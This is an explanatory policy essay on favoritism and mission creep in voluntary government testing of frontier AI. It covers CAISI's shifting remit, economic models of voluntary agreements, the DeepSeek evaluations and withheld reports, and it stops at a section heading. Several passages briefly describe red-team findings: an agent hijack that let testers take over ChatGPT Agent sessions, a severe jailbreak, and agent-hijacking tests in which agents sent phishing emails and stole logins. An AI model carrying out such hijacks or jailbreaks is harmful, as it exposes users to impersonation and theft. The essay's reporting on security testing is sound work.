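# Favoritism and mission creep in voluntary government review of frontier AI models

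## How voluntary review works and how it can go wrong

In a voluntary government review of frontier AI, a company lets a public body test its AI model although no law requires it to. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. In the United States, the testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was also called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both carry out pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release.

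No statute settles who must take part in voluntary review or what officials may do with the results, so much depends on private agreements and the judgment of whoever holds office. This leaves room for favoritism and mission creep. Favoritism means treating comparable firms differently in ways that the scheme's stated criteria do not explain. Mission creep means expanding the scheme's subjects, powers or uses beyond its original purpose without a new public decision. Either can happen without the other, and neither requires bad faith.

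### What a developer hands over and what it gets back

An evaluation starts when the developer gives testers access to the model, often in a different version from the one customers will use. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. These versions are useful because a public model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have helped.

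Reviewers need other material to test the safeguards themselves. The UK AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarizing the tests on OpenAI's systems, lists "helpful-only" variants (versions that comply where the public model would refuse), the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, and live signals from the classifiers that flag dangerous text. Developers sometimes share a specialized model, as OpenAI did when it gave both institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work.

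According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and report back through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

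Developers mostly get back a list of weaknesses. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with a hijack of the agent, and their exploit worked about half the time. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen further vulnerabilities while working on the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reported that one jailbreak (a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards) was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. These accounts originate with the companies and the institutes, which both have reason to present the work as a success, and NIST refers readers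 to the companies' blog posts for the details. Still, the fixes are specific, and a developer could not easily have bought the same help elsewhere.

The results also go to government. NIST says the purposes of the agreements include "voluntary product improvements" and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and international AI competition. The UK institute also says it aims both to inform governments and to help developers secure their systems. Officials can keep finding uses for a result after the developer has fixed the flaw and no longer needs it. Much of the mission creep in voluntary review starts this way.

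One reason companies agree to voluntary review is to draw on government expertise. Anthropic, quoted by CyberScoop, cites governments' knowledge of intelligence analysis and threat modeling. Another reason is publicity, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the company as among the first to sign voluntary agreements. Companies also have a political motive. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a voluntary testing period partly because they saw no clear legal authority for a compulsory one. In the version published by the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), they write that developers would gain by avoiding a public backlash and perhaps heavier formal requirements. Firms have similar motives in environmental policy. Delmas and Terlaak (2017), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, found that firms use such agreements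 to lighten their regulatory burden, build skills ahead of competitors and advertise their good conduct to customers.

Voluntary review takes staff time and carries the risk of sharing a model without safeguards outside the company. A developer that waits for government testing also releases its model later than a rival that does not.

### Favoritism and a test for it

Unequal entry occurs when officials admit one firm and keep out a comparable one. The US order of June 2026 on frontier models introduced two selections where this could happen. One is the selection of covered frontier models, which are models that the government finds to exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. The other is the selection of trusted partners, which are organizations that receive those models before general release so that they can find and patch weaknesses early. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein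 (2026) supported a leaked draft of the order, but warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a secret benchmark combined with a say over partners "hands officials a lever to pick winners and losers." A company that is not chosen as a partner may be less prepared for new cyber threats than a competitor that is.

Unequal treatment happens among firms already in the scheme when one waits longer than another, faces harder tests, or suffers a heavier consequence for the same finding. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested goes ahead.

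Even when entry and testing are the same for everyone, firms can benefit unequally from rewards such as contracts, lighter inspection or official praise. The US Environmental Protection Agency has run voluntary programs with and without such rewards. It declared one program "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that joining brought no relief from enforcement and staying out brought no extra scrutiny. Participants in a later program could report less often and got more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Such rewards are not favoritism if the agency publishes them and any qualifying firm can earn them. They become favoritism when two qualifying firms receive different rewards, or when a comparable firm had no way to join.

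The test for all of these has three steps: name the criterion that the scheme has stated for the decision, find a firm that is comparable on that criterion, and ask whether the criterion explains the difference in treatment. Suppose one developer's model clears review in ten days and another's takes sixty. If the stated criterion is cyber capability and the second model scored far higher, the criterion explains the gap. If the scores were equal, officials need another reason that they had stated beforehand. Or suppose the second model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run its trained parameters. A longer review may well be sensible because nobody can recall such a model after release, but it passes the test only if the criteria mentioned irreversibility before that developer entered the scheme.

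The second step is awkward in practice. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported updated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Almost any two of these five companies will differ in some way that an official could cite after the fact. The first step fails altogether when the criterion is secret, and the verdict on favoritism should then be "unknown".

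### Mission creep and how it differs from adaptation

Detecting mission creep means comparing a scheme with its own past, and four things are worth comparing.

Mission creep can add to the list of risks tested, as when a scheme that began with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons starts to check a model's political slant. (The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine secret demands about content as a condition of release, though it reports no such demand.) It can also extend the review from the few most capable models to weaker or open-weight ones. Officials can put the results to new uses, so that findings a developer shared in order to repair a flaw might end up in a procurement decision, a trade negotiation or an enforcement case. Finally, mission creep can change who decides. At the outset the developer decides when to release and technical staff decide what to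 test, but political officials can take over either decision. The trade site VKTR (2026) describes a fear among AI companies of this last kind of change, which it calls "approval creep", where voluntary safety reviews gradually become mandatory authorization.

Not every change to a review scheme is mission creep. Attackers invent new methods, and a scheme that tested only for old ones would soon be of little use. A change is adaptation if it serves the scheme's original purpose, as when testers add a new jailbreak technique to their cybersecurity tests. Otherwise, it is mission creep unless someone with the authority to make the change decided on it in public. A law from Congress that required a license for every frontier model would greatly expand government power, and many people would object to it, but it would not be mission creep. An internal memo that quietly routed test results to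 a purchasing office would be mission creep, even though the change is much smaller.

A vague original purpose and flexible drafting can both blur this line. Almost anything falls within "national security", so a comparison with the original purpose has to start from the earliest specific account of what officials meant to test and why. NIST notes that the 2026 agreements have the flexibility to respond rapidly to advances in AI. That flexibility makes the scheme easier to adapt, but it also lets the scheme change without anyone having to ask for a new decision.

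Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one. They argue that the risk is worth taking, in part because without a settled process the government still gets access to models, but through back channels and on terms it sets case by case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls that situation "opaque and essentially lawless". This matters for both tests, because without a stated criterion or purpose there is nothing to judge officials' conduct against.

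### Regulatory capture

Both failures may share a cause in regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. The usual starting point is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political influence will usually prefer control over who can enter the market to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new rivals to share it. His evidence included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

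One of his smaller examples exposes a gap in the test for favoritism. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. The lower limit applied to the trucks that competed with the railroads. Anyone who applied the three steps would find that a stated criterion fully explained the difference, because the criterion itself favored the railroads. The same could happen in AI review if established developers helped to design a test that cost them little but cost a newcomer a great deal. So it matters who wrote the criteria as well as whether officials followed them.

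Stigler's thesis should not be taken at full strength, however. A ProMarket essay written fifty years after his article lists overclaiming first among the article's core weaknesses, and gives the famous line about industry acquiring regulation as the main example. The largest firms also do not always win in Stigler's own data. Under the 1959 US oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, which he attributed to small firms' extra political influence. The role of big AI companies in designing a review is a reason to examine the review closely, but it does not establish capture.

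### The threat behind a voluntary scheme

Capture explains why officials might favor certain firms in a scheme, but not why a firm would accept demands it dislikes when it is free to leave. The background threat explains why a firm would stay, because the firm expects a penalty or stricter rule if it declines.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built an economic model of pollution agreements around such a threat, and returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Its simplest version, which appears in SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of college notes based on a textbook by Charles Kolstad, runs as follows. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement. If the firm refuses, the legislature may impose a mandatory rule, with some probability *p*. The firm compares the certain cost of joining, *J*, with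 the cost of the mandatory measure, *M*, weighted by its probability, and it joins if

*J* ≤ *p* × *M*

The right-hand side is also the most that the regulator can demand, because above that level the firm does better to risk legislation. The regulator, in turn, will refuse any deal that is worth less to society than the gamble on legislation. A bargain is possible between these two limits because voluntary measures let the firm choose its method and so cost less per unit of pollution avoided. Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that a more likely threat of legislation generally leads the firm to agree to more cleanup. This is desirable in their setting, where a high enough probability of legislation can even bring the agreement to the socially ideal level of cleanup, though nothing guarantees that it will.

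The following example applies the model to AI, using invented numbers. Two developers with comparable AI models receive the same written invitation. Joining would cost each $20 million in staff time and delay. Both fear an export-control directive, a binding government order that restricts the transfer of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The directive would cost either firm $500 million. The first developer, which has no particular allies in government, puts the chance of an order at 10 percent if it refuses, while the second has friends there and puts it at 2 percent.

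| | Developer without allies | Developer with friends in government |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of joining | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance of an order after refusal | 10% | 2% |
| Expected cost of refusal | $50 million | $10 million |
| Decision | Joins | Declines |
| Further demands it would bear | Up to $30 million | None |

The break-even probability is 4 percent ($20 million divided by $500 million). The first firm is above it and joins, while the second is below it. Officials could then add up to $30 million in further demands before the first firm would do better to leave, so the threat makes room for mission creep. They might use that margin for better safety tests, but they might equally use it for matters outside the scheme's purpose, such as reports on competitors or changes to what the model will say, and the firm would go along with those too. Its consent shows only that the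 total cost was less than $50 million.

The second developer stays out without much risk, although the written rules are identical and the models comparable. No stated criterion explains why refusing costs it less, so the difference is favoritism, and it would not appear in any of the scheme's documents. Bringing that developer in would not necessarily fix the problem, because officials would have to cut its cost of joining to $10 million, for example by shortening its review, and the scheme would then treat the two developers unequally.

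A visible penalty against one company makes refusal look riskier to the others. If it raised the first developer's estimate of the chance of being penalized for refusing from 10 to 20 percent, the expected cost of refusal would double to $100 million and the room for further demands would grow from $30 million to $80 million, even if the rules stayed the same. The Center for American Progress makes essentially this claim about 2026, calling the government's use of export controls against Anthropic an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

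The simple model leaves out several things that matter in real cases. It treats *p* as given, whereas *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the probability as the outcome of a contest for political influence, the formal counterpart of having friends in government. The simple model also assumes that a firm cares only about its average cost, but a company that a $500 million order would ruin might pay far more than $50 million to avoid that risk. Finally, *J* is the cost of joining minus the benefits, so it is negative for a developer that values the free security testing highly enough. Such a developer would join without any threat, which means participation alone does not prove pressure.

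Refusal is just as ambiguous when the threat applies to a whole industry. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, work through a case with two identical firms that must together cut emissions from 20 units to 16 or face a tax. If both cut, each earns $96. If only one does, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. If neither does, the tax leaves each with $64. Each firm does better by doing the opposite of the other, so the stable outcome is one volunteer and one free rider, with no official favoring anybody. A developer would be a free rider in this sense if it stayed out of AI review because it expected others' cooperation to prevent a licensing law. An export-control directive against a single company works differently, since a rival's cooperation wouldn't protect that company.

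It also matters whether developers agree to common terms or sign separate agreements. Manzini and Mariotti (2002) found in *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements* that when a regulator negotiates with several firms in one market, the toughest firm essentially determines the outcome for all. Common terms would then give a developer without allies some protection, because officials could ask of it only what the most resistant company would accept. Separate agreements let officials demand whatever each developer is afraid to refuse.

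## The US testing center and its changing remit

The center that tests frontier models for the US government has had three names in three years. Congress has not defined its tasks in a statute, so anyone looking for mission creep has to compare how officials have described its work over time. The earliest description dates from November 2023, when the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute.

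### From safety to security and competition

The department set up the institute "to lead the U.S. government's efforts on AI safety and trust," chiefly by evaluating the most advanced models. Its staff would also write testing standards, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers a place to study new risks and known harms. The Biden administration also had NIST form a consortium of outside organizations to support the development of "safe and trustworthy AI," according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). This purpose was broad enough to cover both a hiring tool that discriminates and a model that helps someone build a weapon.

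In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release" and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested one model from each company and published the results. Those tests dealt mainly with biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The institute was therefore already concentrating on a few severe dangers before the presidency changed hands, although its official purpose was much wider.

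The first sign of a new direction was a revised research agreement that NIST sent to the consortium's members, as Wired reported in March 2025. NIST had removed the earlier references to "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness," and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness." The previous version had encouraged work on the problem of models discriminating by gender, race, age or wealth.

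This instruction is the strongest evidence that a political subject entered the center's work without a public decision. But it went to outside research partners, not to the staff who test unreleased models, and it does not show that anyone scored an American developer's model for political slant. The center's published mandate includes no such task.

That mandate dates from June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. In the launch statement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current web page, repeats the statement's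 list of tasks almost word for word. The list keeps the voluntary agreements with developers and the evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," but drops the authentication of AI-generated content and the word "safety."

Other tasks were new. The center would assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It would look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last task is an awkward fit with testing, because the center now argues on behalf of the industry whose products it examines. A disappointing test result could make that advocacy harder, though the dual role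 doesn't establish regulatory capture.

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. It also told the center to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. Although the administration wanted more official attention to Chinese government misinformation, it called in the same plan for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, as MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes.

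By March 2026 the center's own summary of its work reflected the new priorities. In a presentation that month, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. The two security areas were the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The other three were the spread of AI through the US economy, an international environment favorable to American AI, and competition with China. The list is only a short one on a slide, and the center was still testing for cyber and biological risks, but a reader would not guess from it that the center began as a safety institute.

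### New partners and a third name

Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of partner developers to five. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the new agreements provide for "pre-deployment testing, post-deployment assessments, and targeted research," and that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives. The 2024 agreements already covered testing before and after release. The larger change was in the stated purpose, which now included understanding international AI competition.

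The announcement soon disappeared from the center's website. White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they finished the June executive order on frontier models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. The agreements seem to have survived, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still named all five companies as the center's partners in July. For a time, though, the public could not find an official record of which developers were in the scheme.

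The mandate contains no rule for choosing those developers. By contrast, when NIST renamed the consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, it invited organizations with relevant technical skills to apply and promised to admit them "on a first-come, first-served basis," FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. An applicant who lost out could check whether NIST had followed that rule, but a frontier developer without a testing agreement has no such rule to cite. No developer has publicly complained that CAISI turned it away.

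The consortium's purpose changed along with its name. NIST said the consortium would now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption," but its six working groups include one on risks and impacts, one on chemical and biological security, and one on bias in generative tools. More of the old agenda remains than the new description suggests. The members' actual work is harder to establish because, as FedScoop noted, NIST has never published records of their meetings or results.

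CAISI also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement for a government platform called USAi, according to a news list from NIST. The center announced this work openly, and evaluating AI for a buyer is different from reusing confidential test results. No public evidence shows that CAISI has passed such results to a purchasing office. But the memorandum makes the same center responsible for both confidential testing and procurement support, so developers would have good reason to ask for a written barrier between them.

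The center's third name brought much less change than its second. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the order left existing regulations, contracts and grants alone. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that, under Marine Corps guidance on the order, the new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI. By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The opening sentence of its mandate is the same as the CAISI-era version reproduced in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, except that "SI" replaces "AI." A developer that signed under the old name has no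 reason to think that its obligations changed.

### What CAISI measured in Chinese models

The evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how the center carried out its new tasks. CAISI published it on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

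| Subject | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Security | Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, US reference models with 8% |
| Capability | Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
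| Political content | Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as US models |
| Market | Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance |
| Market | Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% from January 2025 |

The security tests would have fitted the institute's purpose in 2023. In an agent hijacking test, evaluators plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, then check whether it follows them instead of the user's request. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model for the headline comparison, which if anything favored DeepSeek. The jailbreaking figures come from one common technique, so they don't show how the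 American models would fare against a more skilled attacker. Even so, the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too wide for small choices in the test design to explain.

To score political narratives, evaluators must decide which statements about China are inaccurate or misleading, and then whether an answer repeats them. They can do this carefully, and a business building a news product on a model would want to know the result. But a fourfold difference could mean 4 percent against 1 percent or 80 percent against 20, which would call for quite different warnings. The exercise is also a poor test of political bias in general, because it looked for distortion from only one government, and a model slanted in some other direction could pass it.

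The cost comparison is the weakest part of the evaluation. NIST says DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it bases this on one American model across 13 performance benchmarks. Tasks that cost $100 on DeepSeek's best model would cost about $65 on that American model. Other American models may cost more, and a company that downloads DeepSeek's parameters and runs them on its own machines faces different costs. NIST also reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000 percent, to roughly 11 times the starting level, but it counts from the month when DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. Neither figure is relevant to whether anyone can misuse the models or attack their users.

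Lutnick used the security and market findings together. "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said in the release, and he called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." A technical evaluation had become an argument for buying American products. The firms that stood to gain included OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply CAISI with unreleased models. The measurements may well be right, and outsiders can check many of them because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run the public benchmarks. They can't check the private benchmarks in the same way, though keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them.

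The favoritism test gives an odd result here, because the stated criterion is nationality, which fully explains the difference in treatment but also helps American companies by design. The mandate singles out adversary systems, and the Action Plan called for published evaluations of Chinese models, so CAISI publicized DeepSeek's flaws while reporting many flaws in American models privately to the developer. The criterion helps American companies much as the lower payload limit for trucks in Stigler's example helped the railroads. Security is a fair reason to treat Chinese developers differently, since they may have to answer to a rival government, but it doesn't justify the cost comparison. The DeepSeek testing also wasn't voluntary review in the usual sense, because CAISI did not need the company's consent to test models that were already public.

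Later evaluations were less flattering to American companies. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, and then GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That puts the Chinese model about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, a much smaller gap than Lutnick's language of domination suggested.

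The GLM-5.2 work was also more carefully qualified. NIST reported that the model seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that users can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they run themselves. It plotted capability with error bars, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91 percent of the time if it scored 400 points higher. Such work suggests that the technical staff could still publish results that complicated the administration's message.

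Six days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, CAISI and an allied government's institute, UK AISI, published a joint assessment of it. This was a security evaluation in the older sense, covering only cyber capabilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete, working attack.

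According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration was debating restrictions on Chinese models that same month, and the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, a "duopoly" that in his view wanted to eliminate open-source competition. No published account shows that CAISI's assessments drove the debate. But the center is part of the department that would impose the restrictions, so it could easily end up supplying evidence for trade policy without any change to its mandate.

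### Directors, money and missing reports

In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Straight Arrow News attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal is more cautious, reporting that some officials felt the decision stemmed from the administration's feud with the company. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, says only that observers attributed the move partly to antipathy toward Anthropic. None of the three accounts cites an official reason.

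A director who used to work for one developer could have a real conflict of interest when the center tests that developer and its rivals. Officials could have dealt with this through a published rule, such as one keeping a new director out of decisions about a recent employer. Past work at an AI company evidently did not by itself rule someone out of a senior post, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, was the center's head of AI safety. The comparison is imperfect, because a director has more power than a technical leader and the White House may have known something about Burns that it did not disclose. Without a stated criterion, it is unknown whether favoritism was involved. Still, the reported explanation would suggest to other developers that a quarrel with the White House can affect who runs the tests.

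Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department confirmed the departure but gave no reason, so it can't be assumed to be a second political removal. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while still heading the Commerce Department office that oversees the center.

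CAISI has added Chinese models, foreign adoption, procurement support and three more partner developers to its work with almost no additional regular money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By its count, UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. Other estimates of the funding gap are larger, mostly because they leave out the loan. A House bill that would write the center into law would raise its regular funding to $20 million a year, the ceiling that House appropriators had set. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, expects the center to need closer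 to $100 million.

Low funding affects independence as well as output. A center that cannot afford enough specialists depends more on developers' cooperation and on other agencies' staff. It also struggles to match private salaries, so staff who leave are harder to replace. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. The company may value a competent tester, or it may prefer a familiar civilian center to the security agencies that gained influence in June, but neither motive is a reason to oppose better funding.

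The dispute over publication began that same month. The Wall Street Journal's sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop releasing its model assessments while the government carried out the new executive order. CAISI kept testing internally. As a civilian body, it had been able to share findings with researchers and the public. Analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

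Publication did not stop completely after the reported instruction. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on July 17 and the Kimi K3 assessment on July 23. Officials may never have meant the instruction to cover Chinese models, or they may have made exceptions. Either way, the public kept learning about foreign models' weaknesses while assessments of American models stayed inside the government. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. In mid-November, NIST's list of AI news contained no model assessment newer than the one of Kimi K3.

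The center has continued to issue technical guidance. In November it published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. On November 24 it released a draft on measuring "uplift," or how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22. Measuring uplift is particularly important for biological and chemical risks, where the question is whether a model makes a would-be attacker more dangerous than a search engine would. Such guidance helps developers test their own models, but it does not disclose the government's findings about any particular model.

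Officials were reluctant to publish even before the executive order. In October 2024 a NIST program ran an exercise in which researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. NIST finished the report near the end of the Biden administration but never released it. According to MPost, it was one of several NIST documents held back because they might conflict with the new administration's policies. A different part of NIST ran the exercise, so this is weak evidence about CAISI's own choices, but it shows that the parent institute was already weighing technical work against political direction in 2025.

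### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, a senior Commerce official said. On November 8 the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former government officials, speaking anonymously, who said the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office.

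The two accounts agree on the direction but differ on the arrangement, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it. So nobody outside government knows whether White House staff can choose which models the center tests, change the wording of a finding or hold back a report. An informal request also leaves no written order for Congress or developers to read.

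The administration's case is about coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. This argument has some merit. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part when the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June, although its staff seem to have tested the technology days earlier. Test results are of little use if they never reach the people making the decision, and having a tester present might have prevented a bad decision.

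But the White House helped create the problem it now proposes to solve. Some officials complained to the Journal that the June order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, and a national security memo from the same period left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. The National Security Agency's role in classified testing has since added another center of expertise. If the problem is that nobody consults the civilian testers, the White House could consult them without taking over their supervision.

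Supporters of the move also expect it to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to the Associated Press. Kratsios looks like a useful ally. He told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and described how hard it is to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry. But Congress, not the White House, sets the center's regular budget. Cairncross, the other official to whom the three would report, was among those who told the center to stop publishing. The move could therefore increase the center's staff while reducing its public role.

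Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings in deference to the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objects to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, because doing so pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. No one has documented an altered finding so far. The center's independence was already limited, since it has always answered to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. But the people who measure a model are now closer to the people who decide what to do about its developer. The closer they are, the more a developer in dispute with the White House has to worry about how the government will use what it shows the testers.

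### Expansion, narrowing or redirection

The center's subject matter has shifted more than it has grown. The center dropped much of its founding agenda on fairness and authentic content, kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and added work on foreign influence and economic competition. Some of the additions did expand its remit, but with a flat budget they probably displaced other work, since staff who compare the running costs of Chinese and American models have less time to look for vulnerabilities.

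Most of this redirection was not mission creep as defined here, because the commerce secretary and the White House announced it in public documents. People who dislike the new tasks know who ordered them and when. One could reasonably object that a press statement is too weak a basis for changing what a national testing body does, and Congress never voted on the changes. The 2025 instruction to the consortium about ideological bias is harder to defend, since the public learned of it from a news report and the center's mandate has never included ideological bias.

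The change in who controls the center comes closest to mission creep. As of November 24, NIST had not revised the published mandate, which describes a Commerce Department unit that acts as "industry's primary point of contact" for testing. A developer relying on that description would not learn that the center's senior staff may report to the White House or that White House officials have told the center what not to publish. Both changes altered the terms on which a company hands over an unreleased model, though neither added a new category of model or risk to the scheme. The five partner developers had no public opportunity to object.

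## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Until then, voluntary review in the United States had relied on CAISI's private agreements with individual developers. The order gave security agencies the leading roles instead and promised developers a written framework. Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Outsiders know its contents only from leaks, accounts of a private briefing and a list of withheld records.

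### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

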